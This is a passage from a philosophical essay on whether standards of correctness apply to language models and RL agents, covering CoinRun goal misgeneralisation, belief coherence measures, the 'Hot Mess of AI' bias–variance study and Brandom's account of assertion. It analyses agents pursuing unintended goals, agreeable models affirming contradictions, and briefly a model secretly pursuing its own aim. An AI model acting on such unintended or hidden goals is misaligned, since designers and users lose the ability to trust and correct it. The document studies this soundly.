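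Grindrod supports the conclusion with Gareth Evans's theory of names, which distinguishes producers from consumers. The producers of the name "Aristotle" knew the man and could add to what people said about him. Everyone alive today is only a consumer of that name, but can still use it to talk about Aristotle. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use.

On this account, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is meaningful and false when a chatbot writes it, and if the tourist believes it, the sentence has failed to do what such sentences are for. This gives a reason to count the chatbot as using the words rather than reproducing their shapes, which the sentence's being false in English would not do on its own. But the error is still in the sentence, and Grindrod's argument would hold even if the chatbot had no internal state that represented Sydney as a capital.

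### False without being at fault

Selected functions can, at least in principle, make it possible for an internal state to be false. If fine-tuning gave some of the chatbot's states the function of tracking capitals, and one of them represents Sydney as Australia's capital, then that state is false. The chatbot needn't be at fault. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that states with content don't by themselves give a system a mind or an understanding of language. The standard they describe distinguishes accurate states from inaccurate ones, but it doesn't require anyone to have accurate ones.

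An internal state can be false even when the system that produces it is working properly. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention animals that have to detect predators, for which many false alarms are better than one missed attack. Suppose an animal uses one unit of energy when it flees needlessly and loses the equivalent of a hundred when it misses a predator. It should then flee whenever the chance of a predator is above about 1%. Most of its alarms may be false, although the detector is doing what natural selection kept it for. Similarly, if training rewarded a chatbot for guessing birthdays, most of its guesses may be false although it is doing what it was trained to do.

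In Williams's example, the model's state was accurate when training ended and became false when Poland moved its capital. Nothing inside the model changed, and it had no access to information about the move.

The state behind a false answer may also be accurate about something else. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their blog post that the contents of models' states may be partly "alien", because training can favour tracking features that people have no concept for. A chatbot that wrongly answered "Sydney" might then have a state that correctly registered such a feature of the conversation, and researchers looking for a false belief about Australia behind the answer wouldn't find one.

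## Is a failure measured by the designer's standard or the model's own?

Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system competently pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. The "mis-" implies that something went wrong but doesn't specify by whose standard.

### The coin and the wall

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks, called agents, to play it using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally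 ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish the intended objective, which is the reward used in training, from the behavioural objective, which is the reward an agent appears to pursue. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent still acts capably in a new environment but scores badly because it appears to pursue a different reward. An agent that dies or gets stuck has a capability failure instead.

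The difference can be hard to see from scores alone. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), a program that picked at random among three rightward moves got the coin in 55.50% of levels by bumping into it. The trained agent got it in 59.13%, which would look like partial success without that comparison. The agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding lava and monsters.

The training levels fit "get the coin" and "go right" equally well, just as sums of numbers up to 56 fit both plus and quus. Small changes to the data separated the two. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

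### What does "mis-" mean?

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, objects to the term "misgeneralization" in the blog post *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*. He thinks it suggests that an agent has a concept and extends it wrongly to new cases. His counterexample is human evolution, where natural selection favoured primates that left more descendants, but humans later invented condoms. They hadn't misapplied a concept of reproductive fitness, because they barely had one and were never pursuing fitness.

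Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, replied that he uses "generalisation" to mean only that an agent gets rewards in some situations and then acts in others. The "mis-" means that the result is not what the programmer intended. Similarly, a programmer whose code does something unexpected will say that it did the wrong thing, without suggesting that it had a plan.

Another commenter accepted this but worried that the word still suggests some natural, correct way to generalise. He proposed "malgeneralization", for an outcome the programmer merely didn't like. Neither he nor Byrnes was sure this was an improvement, partly because people might take it to mean "malicious generalization".

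Soares and Byrnes disagree less than they seem to. Soares denies that the system broke a standard of its own, but Byrnes never claimed that it did. On Byrnes's reading, the agent that ran past the coin is wrong by its designer's standard, as an inaccurate thermometer is. I also think Byrnes's word is slightly better than the substitute, because a program can do exactly what its programmer intended and still produce a result she dislikes.

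But the programmer's intention may not cover the new case. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. They call this goal misgeneralisation if the agent was meant to collect lines rather than gems. The reward for reaching yellow lines doesn't settle which was meant, and designers who had never thought about separating colour from shape would have had no intention that settled it either. One of the researchers conceded in the discussion of Soares's post that it is "generally sketchy" to extend a reward function beyond the training distribution. The designers can decide what they want from now on, but choosing the gem would then count as a mistake only in retrospect.

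### Goals that an observer ascribes

As with the frog and the fly, it is hard to determine the CoinRun agent's own standard from its history of selection. Training kept whatever led to the coin, and in every training level moving right led to the coin.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who began writing about what he called the intentional stance in 1971, started from prediction instead. Someone predicting a chess computer's next move could in principle calculate what every electron will do, which is the physical stance. She could read the program and assume that it will run as written, which is the design stance. Or she could assume that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a good move, which is the intentional stance. Against a strong program, the intentional stance is often the only practical one. Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if this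 strategy reliably predicts its behaviour. He didn't regard them as fictions, because an observer who refused to use the strategy would miss a real pattern in the system's behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues turn a similar comparison into a calculation. For any path $\tau$ that the agent takes, they ask how probable the path would be if the agent had a goal, and how probable it would be if the agent were a mere device:

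$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R) \qquad\quad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The first sum runs over possible goals $R$ and the second over mechanical rules $d$ for choosing moves. The weights $\eta$ give how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if its reward is low and the first sum is, on average, larger than the second.

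They tried this on a small grid, using invented examples of each kind of behaviour. One agent kept going to the square where its target used to be. The negative log probability of its path, which is lower for a better fit, was 14.1 if it had a goal and 30 if it was a device. This gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was goal-directed. Another agent had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. Its values were 72 with a goal and 69 as a device, and the probability that it was goal-directed was 0.0674.

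If the CoinRun agent's goal is to move right, then it succeeds when it runs past the coin and would fail if it fell into lava on the way. So the intentional stance does supply a standard that differs from the designers', but the agent's best-known failure doesn't count as a failure by that standard.

The standard also depends on the observer's choices. An observer could say that an agent that died in lava had the goal of moving right and then dying at that very spot, in which case it succeeded perfectly. A sensible observer rules this out by giving such an odd goal low weight beforehand. Langosco and colleagues admit that defining useful weights is generally hard. David Lewis's reply to the quus puzzle similarly didn't settle how much fit to give up for a simpler rule.

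It isn't even clear which part of the agent to interpret. Each agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable to see whether the agent was heading for the wall or just going right. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall all 114 times it got there. By the critic's estimate, the actor kept leaving the best place in the level, which looks like a failure by a standard inside the agent, as when a person acts against her own better judgment. But the critic doesn't choose the moves, so an observer who wanted to predict them would do better to ignore it. On Dennett's view, that is a reason not to treat the critic's estimate as the agent's goal.

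### Does having beliefs bring norms with it?

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave rationality a larger role. He imagined an interpreter who has to work out both what a stranger believes and what the stranger's words mean, knowing neither at the start. The interpreter can make progress only by assuming that the stranger's beliefs are mostly true and mostly fit together. Davidson called this the principle of charity. He thought that a creature whose states didn't broadly meet these standards wouldn't have beliefs at all.

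An interpreter can attribute a false belief to a speaker only if she assumes that the speaker is right about a good deal else. Suppose a chatbot says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. To take this as a false belief about Australia's capital, she has to assume, for example, that the chatbot is right that Australia is a country and that Sydney is a city in it. If it also said that Sydney was a kind of soup and that capitals were plants, she would have no reason to think it had any belief about Australia.

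If Davidson is right, anything with beliefs is subject to norms of rationality simply because it has beliefs, and no designer needs to impose them. But this doesn't settle whether a chatbot has beliefs. An interpreter may find it convenient to treat the chatbot as a believer, and a critic can say that the norms then belong to the interpreter.

Hofweber and colleagues try to state when the norms apply. They grant for the sake of argument that a language model's internal states represent the world, then ask whether any of those states are beliefs. If someone who isn't the head chef at a French restaurant believes that she is, she has made a mistake, but she can imagine it without making one. On their view, truth is part of the standard of correctness for belief but not for imagining.

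They think fine-tuning for truthfulness can supply that standard but pre-training can't. Even a model of the world inside a pre-trained system would do its job if it were false, as long as it were simpler and helped to predict the text. They suggest that connecting the system to a camera, or training it on text that people selected because it was true, might also supply the standard. Text that merely happened to be true wouldn't be enough, because a state's function depends on what it is supposed to do, not on what it does by luck.

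Coherence norms follow from the standard of truth. A claim and its denial can't both be true, so at least one of two contradictory beliefs must be defective. A pre-trained model that contradicts itself need not be defective by the standard of matching its training text. People contradict one another in that text, so the model may match it well by agreeing with both sides.

Hofweber and colleagues extend this to degrees of belief. To find out how strongly a model believes a claim $p$, they ask it whether $p$ is the case and compare two probabilities:

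$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Here $as(p)$ is the total probability of replies that assent, such as "yes" or "sure", and $ds(p)$ is the total probability of replies that dissent. The formula leaves out evasive replies.

Suppose a model fine-tuned for truthfulness gives a probability of 0.30 to assent and 0.10 to dissent when someone asks whether Sydney is Australia's capital. Its degree of belief is assent's share of that total, or 0.75. When someone asks whether Sydney is *not* the capital, it gives 0.20 to each, so its degree of belief is 0.50. The two degrees of belief should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.25.

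A 1998 argument by the philosopher James Joyce explains why this is a defect. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances between degrees of belief and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. The model's score is 0.3125 if Sydney is the capital and 0.8125 if it isn't. If its degrees of belief had been 0.625 and 0.375, its scores would have been about 0.281 and 0.781. Lower scores are better, so the coherent pair is more accurate whatever the facts are, and one can show that the model has fallen short without looking up Australia's capital.

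Inconsistency between a model's states is a better candidate for a failure by the model's own standard than a single false answer is, because we can identify it by comparing the states with one another rather than with what anybody wants. If training made truth the standard for those states, they would still fall short of it even if the designers changed their minds about what they wanted.

However, the Brier score matters only if the model's states are supposed to be accurate, so the argument depends on the claim about fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also rewards what raters believe, so raters who disagree with one another could reward a model for incoherent answers.

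The method for measuring belief may also pick up agreeableness. If fine-tuning made a model agreeable, it would be more likely to say "yes" to both a question and its negation, and the total of 1.25 might reflect that rather than a conflict between beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues set aside models that can lie, because their method uses only a model's answers, but an agreeable model causes the same problem without lying. The chatbot that wrote a false sentence about Sydney for a teacher's quiz and told a tourist the truth would also appear to contradict itself, although nothing would be wrong with either answer.

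Hofweber and colleagues point out that a model's self-contradictions are hard to classify, because developers pre-train the model on incoherent text and then fine-tune it for truthfulness. A contradiction may violate a norm of coherence, or it may show that the model has matched its data well. To tell these apart, they and others trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose coherence they could control. They report that the model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was, and say that this largely favours the view that rational norms are effective in models. I don't find this persuasive, because a system that only copied the proportions in its data, with no norm of coherence, would also track how incoherent the text was.

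### Slips and missing abilities

Davidson's background of things that a speaker gets right also allows for occasional slips. In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, her knowledge of her language, from her performance, how she uses it on a given occasion. "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" is grammatical, but most people lose track of it. They can work it out with a pencil, so the failure is in their memory rather than their knowledge of grammar.

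A wrong answer is a slip if the system has the ability to give the right one and something interfered. The natural test is to remove the interference and leave the ability unchanged. If Jones is tired and gets 68 + 57 wrong, she can try again after a night's sleep. The addition network has no similar interference to remove. If researchers found a part that supplied the carry and could switch it on for this sum, they would have some reason to call the error a slip, but they would be supplying the missing carry, not just removing interference.

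Comparisons between people and models often ignore this distinction. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that researchers should make such comparisons "species-fair" by giving both sides similar constraints. Andrew Lampinen's *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022) gives a good example. Earlier research had found that language models handled nested sentences less reliably than people, but the people had received instructions and practice and the models had not. When Lampinen gave large models a simple prompt, with much less guidance than the people had received, the models did better than the people.

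The prompt didn't change any weights, so whatever made the difference was already in the models. This doesn't show that every ability a prompt can bring out is the model's real competence. Another prompt could ask a chatbot to add like a pupil who forgets to carry, and it might answer 115. The same weights would then contain both an ability to add correctly and an ability to add badly. We can call one the competence and the other a lapse only if we have already chosen a standard.

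Looking inside a model can show that it has the information it needs for a right answer. Barman and colleagues did this for the last digit of a sum, and Zorik Gekhman and colleagues studied facts on a larger scale in *Inside-Out* (2025). They trained a probe to score answers using the internal states of three open models. The probe ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than the models' own output probabilities did, with an average relative gap of 40%. In some cases the internal states clearly indicated the right answer, but the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

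Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on answers that they had already labelled as right or wrong, so it shows that the model's states carry information an outsider can use, but not that the model knew the answer and failed to express it. Hofweber and colleagues compare this to tracks in the snow, from which a person can learn which animals have passed even though the snow itself has no knowledge of them. If researchers changed the states and the model's answers changed to match, that would be better evidence that the model itself used the information.

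The CoinRun agent ran past coins again and again, so its failure wasn't a slip. Nor was it mainly a lack of skill, since the agent had most of the skills it needed to reach the coins. Telling such a case from a slip seems to require looking at many attempts.

### Bias, variance and the choice of a target

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this by putting the same question to the same model many times. They wanted to know whether advanced AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They divide a model's error into bias, which is how far its average answer lies from the target, and variance, which is how far its individual answers scatter around that average. One version of the calculation uses the Brier score:

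$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - f \rVert^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\lVert y - \hat f \rVert^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat f - f \rVert^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

Here $y$ is the target, $f$ is the model's answer on one attempt and $\hat f$ is its average answer. Each is a list of numbers, one for every possible answer. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if every attempt gives the same wrong answer.

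For the second digit of 68 + 57, the addition network assigned a probability of 0.6 to a 1 and 0.3 to a 2. Suppose that it assigned the remaining 0.1 to a 0 and that the other two digits never vary. If the program always writes the most probable digit, the network answers 115 every time. If the program draws digits at random in proportion to their probabilities, the network answers 115 in 60% of attempts, 125 in 30% and 105 in 10%. With 125 as the target, the random draws have a squared bias of $0.7^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.86$ and a variance of $1 - (0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.54$.

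| How the program chooses digits | Target | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 125 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0% |
| At random | 125 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 1.40 | 39% |
| At random | 115 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 68% |

Every row uses the same weights. Changing a setting in the program that reads out the answers takes the network from perfectly "coherent" to 39% incoherent. The last row assumes the makers wanted a model of pupils' mistakes. Its answers are the same as those in the row above, but the share of error from variance rises to 68% because the makers wanted something else.

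For their main experiments, Hägele and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. They collected at least 30 answers per question on graduate-level science, general knowledge and safety, and 30 attempts at each of 500 software repairs. When the models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from variance. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding, although they report it mostly as trends in graphs.

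Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median for that question had a much larger share of variance than those with less, but similar accuracy. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long argument can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one, in which case the effect would come from the questions and not from the models.

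The results for size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the share of error from variance stayed level or rose, and that trend was noisy. A simpler experiment gave a clearer result. The researchers trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so they seemed to learn to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

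Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion would follow more easily if bias indicated a different goal and variance indicated slips. A critic posting as RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a tendency to do something else. The addition network supports his point. When it answers 115 every time, its error is all bias, but nobody would say that 115 is its goal. One of the researchers correctly replied that a model secretly pursuing its own aim would show bias, but a model that had never learned to carry would show it too.

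Variance is no better as a sign of slips. A model that has no information about someone's birthday may guess a different date each time, but these guesses aren't slips, because the model has no ability to get the date right. Conversely, people may lose track of the sentence about the mouse every time they hear it, which would be a consistent failure of performance.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a more direct test for models that go wrong during long tasks. Researchers would repeat the relevant instructions just before the decision that went wrong. If the failure disappears, the model was able to do the task but had lost the information. The post predicts that most of the measured incoherence is of this kind, but reports no experiment.

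The word "incoherence" can also lead readers to confuse the measure with the norms that Hofweber and colleagues discuss. A model that always says "yes", both when asked whether Sydney is Australia's capital and when asked whether it isn't, contradicts itself but has no variance. In the Brier version, when there are only two possible answers, the share of error from variance equals the proportion of right answers, so a model that is right nine times in ten scores as 90% incoherent. One of the researchers accepted that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured.

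Bias can only be measured against a target. RobertM complained that a rock would count as extremely coherent, and the researcher who replied said the measure is undefined for a rock until someone specifies an objective. Variance can be measured without a target, which is why it is 0.54 in both of the last two rows of the table. Hägele and colleagues could measure it even for questions with no agreed answer, by turning each reply into a list of numbers and measuring how much the lists varied. But they still had to decide which differences mattered. For the software repairs, they recorded only which tests each program passed, so two very different programs that passed the same tests counted as the same answer.

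They also divide bias into the distance between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the distance between that objective and what the designers intended. The CoinRun agent's failure is of the first kind, since the reward for the coin was exactly what its designers wanted. But both distances are measured from a standard that people set. If the agent's own goal really is to move right, this scheme counts that goal only as a deviation from the human standard.

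## Must a speaker answer to others before norms apply to it?

An observer can measure the CoinRun agent against any goal she likes, but she can't ask it why it ran past the coin. Some philosophers think the norms of speech and thought apply only to someone who can give reasons and answer other people's objections. That would exclude the addition network, which can output only digits. A chatbot is harder to classify, because it can at least produce the words of a defence or an apology.

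### The space of reasons

Sellars claimed in 1956 that when we call a state knowledge, we are placing it in the space of reasons, where people justify what they say, rather than describing it empirically. A parrot could learn to squawk "red" at red things as reliably as a child says it. Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's view, points out that the child can also conclude that a red ball isn't green and, if someone asks how she knows, say that she is looking at it in daylight. Sellars thought the child's report expressed knowledge only if she also recognised that such reports are reliable.

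Knowledge can still have causes. A scientist could trace the causes of the child's report, from the light to her vocal cords, but this wouldn't show whether she was justified in making it.

In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell contrasts the space of reasons with the realm of law, where natural science explains events. He warns that a merely causal explanation can give us an excuse when we wanted a justification. If a chatbot says "Sydney" because that answer was the most common in its training text, that history may excuse the answer, but it is no reason to think Sydney is the capital. McDowell thinks people learn to respond to reasons through their upbringing, which gives them a "second nature". On his view, the reasons are there for the child to discover. Brandom makes the norms depend more on how speakers treat one another, so we can learn more from his account about what a chatbot would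 have to do.

### Keeping score

*Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* (Sambrotta, 2026) summarises two simpler accounts of rules that Brandom rejects. If following a rule always meant consulting an explicit statement of it, a speaker would need a second rule for applying the first, and so on without end. If it only meant behaving regularly, there would be no difference between breaking a rule and having a different habit. Brandom instead holds that people follow rules by taking part in a practice where they treat one another's moves as correct or incorrect.

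The main move is assertion, which commits the speaker to a claim, whether or not she is entitled to that commitment. What she has committed herself to depends on the claim's inferential role. *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (Muhammad, 2026) explains that this role covers what follows from the claim, what supports it and what it rules out, given other beliefs. For example, "it's red" suggests that a raspberry is ripe but that a blackberry isn't.

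Suppose Mia tells Tom that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Tom believes that Australia's parliament sits in the capital, so he also counts her as committed to the claim that it sits in Sydney, whether or not she has thought about it. He then finds an atlas that lists Canberra as the capital. Mia must defend her claim, perhaps by showing that the atlas is wrong, or withdraw it. She withdraws it and accepts that the capital is Canberra.

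| Stage | Mia's commitments, by Tom's score | Is she entitled to them? |
|---|---|---|
| Mia makes her claim | Sydney is the capital; parliament sits there | Yes, until someone challenges her |
| Tom cites the atlas | The same | Not unless she can answer him |
| Mia withdraws her claim | Canberra is the capital; parliament sits there | Yes, because of the atlas |
| A week later, she says "Sydney" again | Both Sydney and Canberra | No, because the claims are incompatible |

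Mia's withdrawal still binds her a week later, so Tom can remind her of it and ask what has changed. Tom and Mia each keep their own score, and neither score is official. Mia might reject Tom's assumption about where parliament sits.

### A chatbot's score

Suppose the tourist corrects the chatbot that told her Australia's capital was Sydney. *Do LLMs Speak?* (Leighton 2026) describes such an exchange, in which the model agrees, apologises and confirms that the capital is Canberra.

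| Stage | The chatbot's commitments, by the tourist's score | What changes in the system |
|---|---|---|
| It answers "Sydney" | Sydney is the capital | The answer joins the text it is processing |
| She says it is Canberra | The same, but without entitlement | Her message joins that text |
| It apologises and says "Canberra" | Canberra is the capital | The apology joins that text |
| In a new conversation, it says "Sydney" again | Both Sydney and Canberra | It starts without the earlier text, and its weights are the same as ever |

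The tourist's score looks much like Tom's. But once she starts a new conversation, nothing in the system corresponds to the withdrawal unless the product stores old conversations. Leighton concludes that no genuine revision took place.

In November 2025, Muhammad tried a similar test within a single conversation, asking Claude Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. It opposed a ban, partly because such companions can provide "genuine comfort", and recommended regulation. When Muhammad made it use harsher terms, such as "commodification of intimacy", it kept its conclusion and compared the companions to social media and dating apps, which governments regulate but don't ban. Muhammad then stipulated that long-term studies had found that the companions worsened mental health. The model agreed that this would conflict with its earlier claim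 and said that a ban would be easier to defend if the harms were severe and widespread.

Muhammad objects that the model described what revising its claim about comfort would involve but never said the claim was false. But someone asked by a stranger to imagine such studies has no new evidence about the actual world, so she shouldn't withdraw what she said about it, and an answer beginning with "if" seems right. Muhammad also concedes that many people would hedge in the same way, but replies that people, unlike the model, belong to a practice in which others can hold them to their words later. That may be true, but then the three answers did little to support the verdict, because on this view even a model that withdrew its claim perfectly would still be outside the practice.

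### The case for exclusion

Schlangen distinguishes participating in a norm, which includes being able to dispute it, from merely conforming to it. A program that captions pictures of tigers with "there is a tiger" merely conforms, whereas a participant could object that the animal was really a large tabby cat. Schlangen mentions an 1893 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, although botanists call them fruit. Smaller repairs are routine, and in one study he cites, which compared several languages, speakers tried to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes.

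Writing in 2022 about systems such as GPT-3, Schlangen thought language systems could only conform. That part of his case has weakened. In an example of Leighton's, a user asks what Paris is known for, then explains that she meant Paris, Texas, and the model apologises and describes the Texan town. A current chatbot can also argue about whether a tomato is a vegetable. Schlangen's other reason is that a system can't "suffer the consequences" of its commitments, so the organisation that deploys it has to take them on.

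The 2026 article "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons", as Sambrotta describes it, holds that chatbots only simulate assertion. Children learn to speak among people who treat what they say as right or wrong, and so hold them answerable for it. According to the article, a language model learns only statistical norms about which words follow which, even when developers fine-tune it on human feedback. The article also rejects two compromises. A chatbot can't usually be asserting things on somebody else's behalf, because no identifiable person is responsible for what it says. It also isn't like a toddler who has partly grasped the norms of inference, because it responds to norms of a different kind.

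Sambrotta agrees with all this and proposes calling a chatbot's outputs "degenerate speech acts". They have the form of assertions, but there is nobody to undertake the commitments that an assertion involves.

These are two arguments, one about how models work and one about their standing among speakers. The first seems weak. When a program checks a model's sums during fine-tuning, it rewards correct totals, however common or rare they are in ordinary text. More importantly, if commitments are a matter of standing in a practice, it is unclear why the model's mechanism should count against it, since a complete account of the neurons in Mia's brain wouldn't mention commitments either.

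The argument about standing doesn't depend on the mechanism. In *Beyond Observable Performance*, Tinto (2026) starts from Kripke's appeal to the community but denies that meeting the community's outward criteria is enough for linguistic competence. On that view, the addition network could satisfy every teacher who saw its answers without meaning anything by them, and better answers alone could not settle whether a chatbot is a speaker.

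### The case for letting models in

Heinrichs and Knell (2021), in *Aliens in the Space of Reasons?*, concluded that recommendation systems had not entered the space of reasons, even though people use their outputs as premises. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, replies that the complexity of neural networks is no obstacle to entering it. Drawing on Brandom, he argues that any AI system able to offer reasons and ask others for theirs has a place there. People who disagree about chatbots could all accept this conditional claim, because they disagree about what offering and asking for reasons requires.

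In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) use Brandom's theory to explain what models' outputs mean. Because the theory starts from public norms rather than speakers' minds, Arai and Tsugawa needn't decide whether a model has intentions. They reject the rival theory that a sentence's meaning consists in the conditions under which it is true. In their view, models produce sentences independently of those conditions, so the rival theory would make the outputs meaningless, which they find counterintuitive. In *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that conclusion and deny that relations among concepts could supply the missing meaning.

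Arai and Tsugawa also propose a theory of truth as consensus, which they connect with the human ratings used in fine-tuning. The second model, which learns to predict those ratings, has this loss:

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the score it gives to a reply, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the reply raters preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. If "Canberra" and "Sydney" get equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If "Canberra", which the raters preferred, scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13.

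The calculation records which reply people preferred, but not what either reply commits the chatbot to. It could therefore capture agreement among raters without capturing the scorekeeping practice Brandom describes. Brandom also wants to distinguish what is correct from what everyone takes to be correct, so that a whole community could be wrong about a capital city. A consensus theory makes that distinction hard to draw.

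Arai and Tsugawa's approach can explain how a sentence has a meaning when the system that produced it isn't a participant, since the sentence gets its inferential role from how English speakers use it. Leighton similarly says that a model's outputs can function as commitments in a conversation, although the commitments belong to people.

Leighton separates several questions that "Do models really speak?" combines. Models' outputs have inferential roles, since people draw conclusions from them and correct them. Whether the outputs are about the world depends on the theory one chooses. They are not under a theory based on speakers' intentions, while the answer is open to dispute under theories based on causal links or selected functions. A pragmatist can say they are if people are entitled to treat them as claims about the world. This requires that others can challenge the claims and that observations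 can defeat them. "The train arrives at 3 p.m." is such a claim because a passenger still waiting at 3.15 has reason to stop relying on it.

But Leighton doesn't think everything depends on the theory. Leighton calls models "norm-sensitive", because they adjust when someone corrects them, but not "norm-responsible", because they don't recognise their claims as their own or themselves as bound by norms. Leighton takes norm-responsibility to require self-consciousness. This is in tension with the rest of the argument, which objects when other philosophers treat the special demands of their theories as conditions for having language. Tom kept Mia's score by what she said and did, without having to establish that she was self-conscious.

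### Would a lasting memory be enough?

The most obvious difference between Mia and the chatbot is that she remembers withdrawing her claim. But forgetting an assertion doesn't cancel it. A woman with severe amnesia may tell Tom that the capital is Sydney, accept his correction and repeat her mistake the next day. She still made a claim and withdrew it, although her friends can't rely on the withdrawal. So a speaker seems to need lasting memory to keep commitments over time, but not to make them.

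Engineers can build systems that retrieve text from earlier conversations, and some chatbots already do this. Leighton replies that "retrieval is not ownership", because the system treats what it retrieves as more text to process and may repeat or contradict it. Leighton says that to own its earlier reasoning, a system would have to identify the reasoning as its own, let it constrain later answers, and resolve any conflict between the two by defending, revising or retracting something.

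Much of that could be built. An agent working on a project for months might keep a list of its claims, check each new report against the list and explain any change. The tourist could then hold it to its withdrawal as Tom holds Mia to hers. Leighton wavers on whether this would be enough. He says in one place that better training won't remove the gap between a tool and an agent, and in another that the analysis covers only current systems and isn't a claim about what artificial systems could never achieve.

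Even with memory, it would be unclear whose commitments the list records. Mia has one body and one conversation at a time, but the same weights can run thousands of conversations at once, with the answer "Sydney" in one and "Canberra" in another. If each conversation is a separate speaker, neither has contradicted itself, and the speaker who apologised to the tourist no longer exists when she returns. If the weights are the speaker, that speaker contradicts itself constantly. A service with a shared record would be a better candidate for the speaker, just as a company can keep its word even if its clerks forget. People would have to decide which of these to hold responsible, but nothing in Brandom's account seems to prevent this.

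### What could a chatbot lose?

After ChatGPT appeared, the journal *Nature* and two bodies that advise editors said it couldn't be an author of scientific papers because it couldn't take responsibility for them. Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs*, goes further and argues that today's machines don't use language. On his view, using language means following rules of inference, and people can learn those rules only if others sanction their mistakes. Sanctions work only on someone who can appreciate them as punishment or reward, and today's machines can't. He leaves open whether future systems could.

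A sanction doesn't have to hurt. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom imagines a community that permits people to enter a hut only if they carry a certain leaf. It might beat intruders with sticks, or it might bar them from a festival, which changes only what they are permitted to do. Speakers can lose standing in a similar way. The boy who cried wolf could no longer make people come, and a chatbot loses some of its authority when the tourist stops taking its word about capitals.

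However, the boy wanted the villagers to come, whereas the tourist's distrust doesn't change the chatbot's weights. An agent would be more like the boy if it lost access to a database after a false report and then checked its work more carefully to regain access. This difference is in how the system behaves, and engineers could change it. But if a sanction must also be unpleasant for whoever receives it, the system must be able to feel, and a better memory won't give it that ability. In his 2026 commentary, Sambrotta no longer rests the case on feeling. He says models lack "not merely sentience" but the capacity to occupy a normative status.

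For now, people have to answer for what chatbots say. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only if at least one person accepts responsibility for them. They also warn against holding people responsible for claims they never asserted. A developer who has never thought about Australia can accept liability for the answer "Sydney", as a carmaker does for faulty brakes, but it would be odd to say she asserted it.

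### Whose withdrawal is it?

*On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory and reaches a conclusion close to Leighton's. Chatbots adapt to what users write, but they don't reflect on their norms and change direction as the theory requires of anyone who communicates.

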